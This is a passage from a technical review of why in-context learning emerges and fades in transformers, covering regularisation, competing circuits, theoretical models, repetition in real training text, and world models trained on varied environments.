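| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More images per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher | Slower |
| More layers | No clear trend | About the same |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 2 | None | None to observe |

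None of these changes stopped in-context learning from fading once it had appeared. When the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from the Llama language models, in-context learning did not appear in every run, but it later faded in every run where it did.

### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which penalises solutions that need large weights. With a moderate penalty, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning did not decline for as long as they trained the network, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the in-context solution needed smaller weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded, and the network did not learn to rely on its weights either.

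Penalising the weights of the feedforward layers or the image encoder reduced the decline of in-context learning, but penalising those of the attention layers alone did not. Earlier research had found that feedforward layers store much of what a transformer memorises, so penalising them probably made memorising harder.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the network's internal vectors. To test this, they trained networks of different widths on tasks that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. Its benefit in the original task therefore probably came from reduced competition rather than a better ability to use the context.

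### Competitors that share a circuit

In 2025, Singh and colleagues traced the change in a smaller transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Each context contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the query. As described earlier, this network eventually stored the character-label pairings but could use them only to choose among labels in the context, a strategy the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. This strategy coexisted with in-context learning between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while the network's output gradually came to follow the stored pairings.

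At first, the network used an induction head. Later, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. The second layer then matched the query directly to its stored label, wherever that label appeared in the context.

The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues combined its final weights with first layers saved earlier in training, the resulting networks reproduced the original rise and fall, except for the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer during training, the network's strategy stopped changing.

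The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed randomly between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer and output weights from a network that had finished training on permanent labels. Random labels make in-context learning necessary, but in this network they also removed one way for half of the circuit to develop.

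That donor network had learned from context earlier, which could have shaped its second layer. The researchers therefore trained another network on sequences that only the later strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million sequences. The layer was probably too undeveloped before that and too specialised afterwards. A network that had fully developed the later strategy did not acquire in-context learning even when they then trained it on ordinary bursty data.

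Singh and colleagues summarised this mixture of help and competition in a small model:

loss = (L_context + μ) L_stored + α ‖a‖² ‖d‖²

L_context is the error of the in-context mechanism, which uses the vectors a, b and c. L_stored is the error of the competing stored mechanism, which uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, and a and d represent the two possible roles of the first layer. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d. In the simulations, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, so the stored mechanism took longer to learn.

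If μ is above zero, a perfect in-context mechanism still leaves some loss, so the network keeps learning d, and the last term then drives a back to zero. If μ is zero, either mechanism can remove all the error, and the faster one remains.

This suggested that in-context learning would persist if changing the training data removed its disadvantage. Singh and colleagues tested this by placing an exact copy of the query image in the context, which made matching easier without changing the labels the network could memorise. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and in a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of declining by the end of training. Bratulić and colleagues had found the least fading with three exact copies.

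### A race between separate circuits

Different strategies can affect each other even when they share no parts. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a transformer with one attention layer and a feedforward network. Each item was a random vector with one of two fixed labels, and each context held 100 labelled items, including the query item. The network memorised the items when there were far fewer than about 10,000 in training, and learned from context when there were far more. Near that number, some runs memorised and others learned from context, with hardly any in between.

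Nguyen and Reddy explained this with a simpler model in which attention supplies evidence from the context, the feedforward network supplies memorised evidence, and the output adds the two. The attention part has two adjustable numbers. β measures how sharply attention selects the matching item, and w measures how strongly the output uses its label. Early in training, they change approximately as

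dw/dt = (c/n)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c/n) w e^β

Here n is the number of labelled items in the context, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on what the network has memorised. The important quantity is c, the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, which starts at about 0.5. If memorising lowers c to 0.05 before in-context learning appears, β and w grow roughly ten times more slowly, and if c falls to zero, they stop growing.

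A larger set of items takes longer to memorise, so c stays high for longer and in-context learning has more time to develop. At first, memorising affects in-context learning but is little affected by it, because the attention part has little effect on the loss until it works. Once it works, in-context learning removes most of the error, and memorising slows down but continues. This also fits the experiment by Ku and colleagues in which easier memorising reversed the order of the two strategies.

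The theory explains more easily why in-context learning comes first than why it disappears. The network adds the evidence from its memorising and in-context parts, so it could finish memorising and still use the context. In Nguyen and Reddy's full transformer, in-context learning faded only if they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights. Once the network had memorised the labels, the attention weights contributed little and the penalty shrank them.

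In each case the penalty worked against the part of the network it was applied to, so this result need not contradict the 2023 finding that regularisation preserves in-context learning. The 2023 networks also lost in-context learning without any penalty, so Nguyen and Reddy's mechanism can't fully explain why it fades. Competition for shared parts, as in the two-layer transformer, may have caused the loss in those networks.

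### A mixture governed by fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted when a network changes strategy without examining its circuits. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: predicting balls drawn from urns, linear regression and a labelling task based on Nguyen and Reddy's. For each, they calculated the predictions of a specialised solution S, which knows the training tasks, and a general solution G, which knows only the distribution those tasks came from. They then described the network's prediction as a weighted average:

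prediction = p S + (1 − p) G

The weight p depends on the number of training steps t:

log( p/(1 − p) ) = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (C_S^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the specialised solution's loss is on the training tasks. C_S and C_G are the complexities of the specialised and general solutions. The researchers estimated each complexity by compressing the code and data that the solution needs and taking the size of the smallest file. The specialised solution includes a list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The general solution usually has the advantage at first because it is simpler. Evidence for the specialised solution, which fits better, then accumulates, though less than in proportion to the number of training steps.

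For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, and calculated ΔL and the complexities separately. They fitted the formula to the predictions of networks trained on various numbers of tasks and for various numbers of steps, then used it to predict the outputs of networks left out of the fit. Across different widths, context lengths and task dimensions, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. On the labelling task, its predictions matched the networks' 92% of the time on average.

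The formula also predicts when the two solutions should have equal weight:

t* = [ log 2 · (C_S^β − C_G^β) / (γ ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the time. In the urn experiments, the time until the switch did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two measured switches came later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had gradually lowered the learning rate, which kept the networks closer to the predicted path, and they attribute the delay to this effect weakening as training went on. If the two solutions make nearly the same predictions on the training tasks, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

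A close fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network literally weighs two solutions. The researchers tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and they consider its measure of complexity a serious weakness, because a short program may be hard for a transformer to implement. Wider networks penalised complexity less, so a value of β fitted to one network does not carry over to another.

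### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen instead calculated the amount of data at which each solution should appear, without fitting any parameters. Their artificial documents use a vocabulary of K words and D topics. A topic is a list of K probabilities, one for each word, and every possible list is equally likely. Each document consists of T words drawn independently from one of the D topics, picked at random. The network trains on N documents to predict each next word.

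The specialised predictor knows the D topics and averages them according to how well each fits the words so far. The in-context predictor knows no topics and relies on counts. If word a has appeared C_a times among t words, its prediction is

r(a) = (C_a + 1)/(t + K)

When there are only two possible words, this is the rule for a coin of unknown bias. It works equally well for old and new topics but takes longer to become accurate. With 512 known topics, about six words are usually enough to recognise one. After many words on a new topic, the excess loss is still about (K − 1)/(2t).

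To predict how much data a network needs for each solution, Cagnetta and Christensen use a standard result from statistics: estimating d numbers from NT words adds about d/(2NT) to the loss per word. The D topics contain D(K − 1) free numbers, so specialisation costs about D(K − 1)/(2NT). It begins when the training words roughly match these numbers, at

N_spec = DK/T

The count-based rule is much simpler. A network can implement it with a linear map from K counts to K predictions, which has about K² weights whatever the number of topics. Estimating them costs about K²/(2NT), and the rule becomes useful once this cost is less than its average gain over guessing every word with equal probability. That gain is

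G = log K − (1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} L_t

where L_t is the loss of the count-based rule on a new topic after t words. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives

N_icl = K²/(2TG)

For the in-context solution to come clearly first, N_icl must be much smaller than N_spec, which requires D to be much larger than K/(2G).

With K = 32, D = 512 and T = 128, specialisation should begin at around 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. For the in-context solution, N_icl is 1,024/(256G), or 4/G, where G is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Even a predictor that knew each topic exactly would gain only 0.41 nats per word over guessing, so G must be lower and N_icl must be more than about 10. Adding up the losses over all 128 positions gives a G of about 0.23 nats, so N_icl is about 17 documents.

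| Topics | N_icl | N_spec | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 | 8 | No separate in-context phase |
| 512 | 17 | 128 | In-context first, then specialised |
| 8,192 | 17 | 2,048 | In-context for much longer |

N_spec marks the start of specialisation, not its completion. A corpus of 128 documents contains about 113 of the 512 topics on average, most of them only once. The network can begin to store those topics, but the corpus contains no information about the rest.

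Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on many combinations of K, D and N. With 512 topics, the losses on old and new topics at first fell together towards the loss of the count-based rule. With more documents, the loss on old topics fell further, while the loss on new topics rose. Across the experiments, the curves for specialisation lined up when plotted against NT/DK, and the early gains on new topics did not depend on D. The amount of data the transformers needed grew in proportion to D, whereas the amount needed by classical methods based on correlations between words grows with D².

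These results concern the amount of data rather than the course of one training run. Each point on the curves is an average over four networks trained on corpora of a given size. The loss on new topics rises when measured at the training step with the lowest loss on fresh documents from old topics. The 2023 experiments combined the effects of more data and longer training, because almost every training step used new sequences.

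### Whether the loss is inevitable

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning inevitably disappears as the corpus grows, unless regularisation or a limit on parameters or training prevents it. Their argument is strong for their own data, because the specialised predictor has the lowest possible training loss, and a large enough network with enough data and training should approach that predictor. As in regression, minimising the training loss also determines how the network responds to new topics, because any sequence of words could have come from an old topic.

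The argument depends on a fixed, finite list of topics. N_spec is proportional to D, so if topics multiplied faster than documents, the corpus would fall further short of the size needed for specialisation. If every document had its own topic, stored topics would never help. But a long list does not by itself prevent specialisation. In the worked case, the count-based rule loses about 22 nats per document because it doesn't know the topic, while the specialised predictor loses at most log D, which is 6.2 nats for 512 topics and 13.8 for a million. Storing a million topics would therefore still improve prediction, but specialisation would not begin until there were about 250,000 documents.

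The specialised solution must also have a lower loss than the general one. Exact copies of the query seem to remove that advantage, and in a 2025 experiment Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted with a fixed set of characters and permanent labels. Omniglot also differs from the topic data because new characters never occur in training, so the training loss doesn't determine how the network must respond to them. A network could memorise every old character and still learn new ones from context, if the two abilities did not compete.

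Limited capacity can also prevent specialisation. Gibson and colleagues argue that their two thresholds, one set by learning speed and the other by storage capacity, explain why the competition looks like a race in some experiments and a shortage of storage in others. Cagnetta and Christensen make a similar point about linear attention, which never moves from the general solution to the specialised one because it can't represent the latter exactly.

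They did not test the exception for regularisation, because they trained all networks without weight decay. The other experiments suggest this exception is too broad. Moderate regularisation of the whole network preserved in-context learning in the 2023 experiments, but Nguyen and Reddy made it fade by penalising mainly the attention weights.

The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues are the hardest results to reconcile with the general claim. Above their threshold of between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, training on more data from the same finite list of tasks improved performance on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the idea that a network trained on many tasks only moves towards the general solution, because in their experiments even these networks drifted slowly towards the specialised one. But they observed that drift in the urn problem, and training of the regression networks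 may have ended before a similar change began.

A shortage of data probably did not cause the delay. A list of 2^15 tasks in eight dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers. The base network trained on 128 million sequences of up to 16 examples, or nearly 8,000 examples for each number. In the topic model, specialisation begins at about one word per number. If regression follows a similar rule, the network had enough data to specialise. Either it could not store the tasks precisely enough, or training did not find the specialised solution. Adding layers to a smaller network raised its threshold, which suggests that limited capacity was at least part of the reason.

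## Evidence from models trained on real text

Documents in ordinary text resemble the episodes used in meta-learning, although nobody designs them that way. A newspaper report of a trial keeps the same subject, author, format and names throughout, and these change in the next document. The defendant's surname may be almost impossible to predict the first time it appears, but the context makes it easy to predict by the fifth.

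Documents in real text only loosely resemble the separate tasks used in small experiments. A document can change subject halfway through, and developers often pack several short documents into one training sequence. Much of the text also depends on grammar and general knowledge, which a model can store in its weights. Researchers can test whether the properties isolated in small experiments matter for real text by changing the text and training a model on it. Comparing finished models, or stages in the training of one model, gives weaker evidence because many other things differ too.

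### How much real text repeats itself

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) splits burstiness into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens (words or fragments of words) that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as last time. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Two of those repeats are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 2/4.

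They measured both in four large collections of text. These are the averages for short and long sequences, using the GPT-2 tokenizer to divide the text:

| Collection | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 17% | 7% | 46% | 14% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 21% | 16% | 53% | 29% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 22% | 14% | 55% | 30% |
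| The Pile (mixed sources) | 34% | 35% | 67% | 54% |

Longer sequences contain more repeats, and those repeats also predict the next token more reliably. Some of this comes from the tokenizer, because a name split into several tokens produces a repeated pair each time it reappears. The table describes the training text, but only an intervention can show whether this repetition affects the model.

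### Removing parallel phrases

Few documents contain anything like a few-shot prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that looser patterns also give rise to in-context learning. Their example is a medical text that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year after similar words, so the first works as an example for the second. Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure. According to the paper, earlier work by Shin and colleagues (2022) studied coarse properties of the training text, such as size and domain, while Han and colleagues (2023) selected data for particular tasks.

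To find parallel structures automatically, Chen and colleagues tested whether learning one phrase helps a language model predict the other. They took one training step on the earlier phrase and measured the change in the later one:

strength = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

Here x₂ is the last token of the later phrase, c₂ is the text before it, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the step. For instance, if the step raised the probability of "2013" from 2% to 3%, the strength would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. Testing every pair separately would take too much computation, so the researchers processed the earlier phrases in groups.

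They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random one, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine small tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the last word of a list. Compared with further training on clean text, accuracy fell by 51% in relative terms, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only 2%. The effect persisted in larger models, and also when they left out pairs that only repeated the same words. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so the model had to use information from well before the current sentence.

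This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and compared the results. But the GPT-2 models could already learn from context before the experiment began. The random tokens appeared where an earlier phrase would normally have helped, which trained the models to treat earlier phrases as misleading. The experiment shows that this kind of text can sustain or destroy in-context learning. To show that a model needs parallel structures to develop the ability, researchers would have to train one without them from the start, which Chen and colleagues considered too expensive.

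### Repeated pairs and induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They cut the text into chunks and selected chunks so that a set share contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. Selecting whole chunks kept the grammar intact, although repetitive chunks may also differ from the others in subject or style. To measure induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, and recorded how much attention went from each token in the copy to the token that had followed it the first time.

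Induction heads became stronger as the share of chunks with repeated pairs increased, but they did not form noticeably earlier. No induction head formed when only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair.

The timing depended on how much text the model processed at each update. If B is the number of sequences per update and C is the length of each in tokens, an induction head appeared after approximately

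updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before the head appears. Doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates by about 35%, though the model reads 30% more text in total. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

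Zucchet and colleagues' earlier experiments found that longer contexts greatly delayed the formation of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that both results are right for their own data. A longer context in the artificial task added more pairs to search through, but longer real text also contains more repetition, and each update includes more tokens. Once those advantages level off, the difficulty of searching may outweigh them. Some of Aoyama and colleagues' models with very long contexts did form induction heads later, but the cause is uncertain.

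To vary frequency and reliability separately, they generated text from the statistics of neighbouring tokens in web pages and trained 60 small models on sequences of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed above a boundary of roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The required reliability was about 20% at a frequency of 50%, and about 37% at a frequency of 10%. The models were more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. When the reliability was only 10%, no amount of repetition was enough. This agrees with Ku and colleagues' finding that a network relies on its prompt only if the cues are good enough. In another experiment with fully artificial text, a Zipfian distribution mattered only near the boundary, and only when the tokens also fell into categories whose members behaved alike.

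The boundary does not apply directly to real text. At CC-100's average frequency of 17%, the formula requires a reliability of about 30%. The average reliability in CC-100 is only 7%, yet induction heads formed in models trained on it in sequences of 64 tokens. This is probably because the generated text applied the same rates to every token, whereas in a real document a surname may repeat very reliably and "the" hardly at all. The average over all tokens can therefore be low even when copying works well for some of them.

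These experiments measured induction heads rather than accuracy on few-shot tasks. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which few-shot learning depended mostly on a different set of attention heads, called function vector heads. Earlier induction heads also do not necessarily mean a better model. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made induction heads appear earlier, but the final loss was lowest with 64 sequences per update and rose with larger batches.

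### Adding repeated sentences

If ordinary text gives models too little practice using the context, adding repetition should help. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested this in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* on four kinds of linear-attention model, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. The models had about 340 million weights and trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages.

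On most tokens, these models did about as well as a model with ordinary attention. But when a token completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the context, their loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher, and the gap grew with distance. Such tokens made up 1.7% of the text, so predicting them better would have lowered the training loss only slightly.

To test whether a shortage of memory could also have caused the gap, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer with the same state size as a layer in the language models to recall random pairs. It recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. The state could therefore hold far more than the language models were using, and ordinary training had not led them to use the extra capacity.

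They then copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same context, so that repeated text made up about 10% of the data. This raised the share of tokens that completed a rare repeated pair from 1.7% to 2.86%. A second method changed the loss instead of the text, giving more weight to tokens that a long context made much easier to predict. If the probability of the correct token is 30% with a short context and 90% with a long one, that token counts three times as much. This multiplier is capped at five. The researchers used both methods only in the last fifth of training.

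| Change in training | Finding facts in documents | Answering questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences and changed loss | +18.5 points | +5.2 points |
| Repeated sentences only | +10.9 points | Not reported as an average |
| Changed loss only | Not reported as an average | +4.6 points |

The combination raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, by 2.0 on average. When the researchers instead used both methods throughout the training of the strongest linear model, it found 48.9% of the facts in documents, close to the 52.1% found by the model with ordinary attention. The linear model's perplexity rose by 1.8. The amount of text, number of updates and state size were the same as in ordinary training, so the gains came from what the models were trained to do.

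The benefits were less consistent when the models had to find a number or word hidden in a long text. Accuracy improved on average but fell sharply on some versions of the task. Repeated sentences helped most when the prompt contained the exact words that had come before the answer, as in training. All these tests measure retrieval from a document, so they don't show whether the models also became better at learning a rule from demonstrations.

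Repetition helps a model learn to use context only if both copies fall within the same context. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead spread copies of whole documents across the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million weights. The repeated documents always took up 10% of the tokens, but the researchers varied how many documents they repeated and how often. At the worst setting for each model and length of training, the loss on new text was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. In the largest model, this was equivalent to wasting a third of the computation.

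Performance was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, around 155 for the largest model and 1,400 for the smallest. When a document reappears thousands of updates later, the earlier copy is no longer in the context, so the repetition mainly encourages the model to memorise the document. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only the loss, but cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues that linked this kind of repetition to weaker induction heads.

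### Repetition, errors and rare facts

A repeated fact can be in both the context and the weights, so a model also has to learn which to rely on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, using artificial biographies so that they could control every fact. Each of 50,000 invented people had a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and gave it three tests: recalling facts about familiar people without context, reading facts about new people from a paragraph, and answering when the paragraph contradicted what it had learned.

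When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When documents described three people twice each, in different words and shuffled order, it learned to do both, and it learned to read from the context first. But whenever the context contradicted a fact the model had learned, even one it had learned well, the model followed the context. The first description had always been right in training, so the model was never penalized for relying on it.

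Kim and colleagues then replaced facts in the first description with wrong ones 1% of the time. The model followed the context at first, but gradually came to rely on facts stored in its weights. Copying from the context could now be right at most 99% of the time, so a well-memorised fact was more reliable. As the model relied more on its weights, it became worse at reading facts about new people from the context, even though its weights held no facts about them.

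Making some people much more common than others largely prevented this loss:

| Wrong facts in the first description | Reading about new people, all equally common in training | Reading about new people, Zipfian frequencies in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With Zipfian frequencies, the model relied on its weights for the most common 5% of people and on the context for the rarest 5%. Rare people appeared too seldom for it to memorise them well, so it still had to learn to use the context. Chan and colleagues had found that common characters supported memorising and rare ones supported using the context, and this result extends their finding to sentences. Unequal frequencies were not enough by themselves, because without any wrong facts the model relied too heavily on the context at every level of confidence.

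These results are causal, but they come from a small model and artificial text. Kim and colleagues also studied models trained on real text, using saved checkpoints of several public Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Again, the models could use facts from the context before they could reliably recall stored ones. When the two conflicted, the models followed the context early in training and their weights later. The largest model ended with the strongest preference for stored facts. Unlike the small model trained on text in which all people appeared equally often, it remained good at reading facts about new people from the context.

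This pattern fits the biography experiments, but nobody varied the repetition, errors or frequencies in Pythia's training text. Pythia's learning rate and many of its other abilities also changed during training, so the order of events alone can't identify the cause. Kim and colleagues likewise present the biography experiments as causal evidence and the public models as correlational evidence.

They also compared two public models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. When the context contradicted a stored fact, Pythia (6.9 billion weights) followed the context 5% of the time before tuning and 78% after. For OLMo (7 billion weights), the figure rose from 39% to 72%. Instruction data differ from web text in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which property caused the change. In the biography model, changing only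 the rate of wrong facts during further training shifted the preference between context and stored facts.

### Recognising a task or learning it

A large language model can combine two abilities when it performs a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". A model that learned about film reviews in training may need the examples only to recognise the task. A model that learns the task from the prompt uses the examples to work out how the labels relate to the reviews. Both models give the same answers when the labels have their ordinary meanings.

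Training on varied documents could teach a model to recognise which of many familiar kinds of document it is reading, or to copy and combine details that are new. Either ability can improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues' tests included changing the tense of verbs, which draws on stored grammar, and copying words, which depends much more on the prompt. A fall in average accuracy across such tasks doesn't show which ability the models lost.

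Changing the labels separates the two more clearly:

| Change to the film-review prompt | If the model only recognises the task | If it learns the labels from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned at random | Still answers by sentiment | Falls to about chance |
| "Positive" and "negative" swapped | Answers by the usual meaning | Answers by the swapped meaning |
| Invented words as labels | Can't tell which word to use | Learns which word goes with which sentiment |
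| Labels that follow an unfamiliar rule | Does not learn the rule | Improves with more examples |

These are idealized cases, and one model may do some of each. With invented labels, for example, it could use stored knowledge to tell good reviews from bad and learn only the new names from the prompt. An unfamiliar rule is the strictest test, but it is hard to be sure that a rule is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. The rule may be a variation on a familiar one, or a combination of several.

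Researchers can more easily guarantee that test content is new when they train small models. Kim and colleagues knew that the people in their reading test had never appeared in training, so the weights could not contain the answers. But the model had been trained to find birth cities in paragraphs about thousands of other people. Aoyama and colleagues tested induction heads on random sequences, which were also new but required a procedure the model had already learned. Such tests rule out recall of the answer, but they do not show that a model can learn a new kind of task.

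Another weakness of swapped-label tests is that, like Singh and colleagues' test, they measure only a preference between conflicting sources. Instruction tuning moved Pythia's preference in such conflicts from one extreme almost to the other, so a preference for stored facts doesn't show that a model is unable to use the context.

The wording of the prompt can change the result while the weights stay the same. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents that accompanied general-knowledge questions. Given the original question, their model with ordinary attention produced the replacement 16.4% of the time. When they ended the prompt with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the figure rose to 73.8%. Testing with the question alone would have greatly underestimated how well the model could use its context.

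## What variety of environments agents and world models need

A robot or game-playing agent has to produce much of its context by acting, while a language model is given its context in a document. The agent's environment may also have far more hidden properties than a coin or a slot machine. Experiments on such agents are harder to interpret because researchers often change the environments, the network and the training objective together. Isolating the effect of variety requires a comparison that changes only the environments.

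*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the faces of the cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. The training method, automatic domain randomisation, generates simulated environments with an ever wider range of properties. The policy was an LSTM, so it could remember evidence about its current environment. Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs that it learned at test time, and they believe this resulted directly from combining memory with a growing range of environments. The hand performed a harder task than the 2018 hand did, but they had also improved the hardware and the accuracy of the simulation. The better simulation improved performance significantly, so comparing the two hands doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

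In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a transformer-based agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. In training, the agent had up to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts. On new tasks it improved within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

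Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so the team selected tasks at the edge of its abilities, which strongly improved its performance. The size and complexity of the task pool affected adaptation, as did the method of selecting tasks and the design of the agent's memory. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world at all. Comparing agents trained on different task pools tests the effect of variety, but AdA's overall success also depended on task selection and memory design.

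### Recognising an environment or learning it

A world model predicts what an agent will observe after an action. It doesn't choose the actions, so researchers can vary its environments without also having to train it to explore. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two ways in which such a model can use its context. In environment recognition, the model stores a separate predictor for each training environment and uses the context to tell which environment it is in:

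p(o | q, C) = Σ_e p(e | q, C) p_e(o | q)

Here C is the context, q is the current situation and action, o is the next observation, and p_e is the stored predictor for environment e. In environment learning, the model works directly from what has happened in the current environment:

p(o | q, C) = p(q, o | C) / p(q | C)

If pressing a button has opened a door on 8 of 10 occasions, a predictor that learns its environment gives an 80% chance that the next press will open it, even in an unfamiliar building. Environment learning is therefore a more general solution than environment recognition.

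Wang, Chen and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error of each method. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. For a context of T steps and N training environments, the bounds are

recognition error ≤ min[ (α/3)(N − 1)/√T, D ] + B

learning error ≤ √( 2|O||S||A| log(4|O|/δ) ) / √T

D is the largest difference between any two training environments, and B is the error of the stored predictor that best matches the current environment. The factor α is larger when environments differ in only a few situations. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The second bound holds with probability 1 − δ once the context is long enough.

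In a familiar environment, B is close to zero if the model has learned that environment well. In a new environment, B remains no matter how long the context gets, while the bound for environment learning keeps falling as the context grows.

For an environment with 10 fully visible states and 2 actions, with α at 2 and δ at 0.05, the bound for environment learning is 51.7/√T. On the training environments, recognition has the smaller bound when there are 78 or fewer of them, and learning does when there are more. This assumes that the environments differ enough for D not to matter. With 100 states, the crossover rises to about 900 environments. The theory therefore predicts that many simple environments favour learning and a few complex ones favour recognition.

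These bounds are too loose to predict an actual threshold. In the smaller example, the second bound applies only after about 11,800 steps. The first understates how well a model can recognize its environment, because the proof implies that the chance of confusing two particular environments falls exponentially with context length. The bounds also leave out the difficulty of storing thousands of environments in the weights, which may be a more important reason for a model to learn a general solution.

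### One, four and thousands of cart-poles

To test the theory, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained world models on the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. They varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length, using a narrow range close to the standard cart-pole and a wide range that added a larger region around it. Every training set contained 25.6 million steps in 200-step trajectories, so only the environments differed.

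| Training environments | Trajectories from each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | 128,000 | No useful adaptation to new cart-poles |
| 4, wide range | 32,000 | Good on these four, much worse on new ones |
| 16, wide range | 8,000 | Better on new ones |
| 8,000, narrow range | 16 | Similar to 16 from the wide range |
| 8,000, wide range | 16 | Clearly the best on new ones |

Both the number of environments and their range therefore mattered. Sixteen cart-poles from a wide range were about as useful as 8,000 similar ones, but 8,000 from the wide range were far more useful than either set. As in the regression experiments, the number of training tasks is not very informative without a measure of how much they differ.

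The model trained on 8,000 widely spread environments needed more than 10 steps of context to overtake the one trained on four. As with the coins, choosing among a few known possibilities takes less evidence than estimating properties that vary over a continuous range.

Longer training on the four environments improved predictions for those four but made them worse for new ones. An early checkpoint of the model was considerably better on unfamiliar cart-poles than the final version. This resembles the transience described earlier. The experiment doesn't show how many training environments would have made early stopping unnecessary.

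Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models were relying on stored environments. For each of 130 new cart-poles, they calculated how well the true physics of the closest training environment would predict its motion. With four training environments, the model's largest errors were close to the errors of this prediction. With more training environments, the model's errors were smaller than the prediction's. This suggests that the model had moved from recognizing stored environments to learning new ones, although a weighted average of several stored environments could also beat the closest one.

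### Long experience as well as many places

The researchers then trained models to predict camera images in simulated mazes with different layouts, textures and objects. Every training set held 320 million images, but the sets differed in the number of mazes and the length of each recording. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios, in decibels, for the predicted next image. A score 3 decibels higher means roughly half the squared error.

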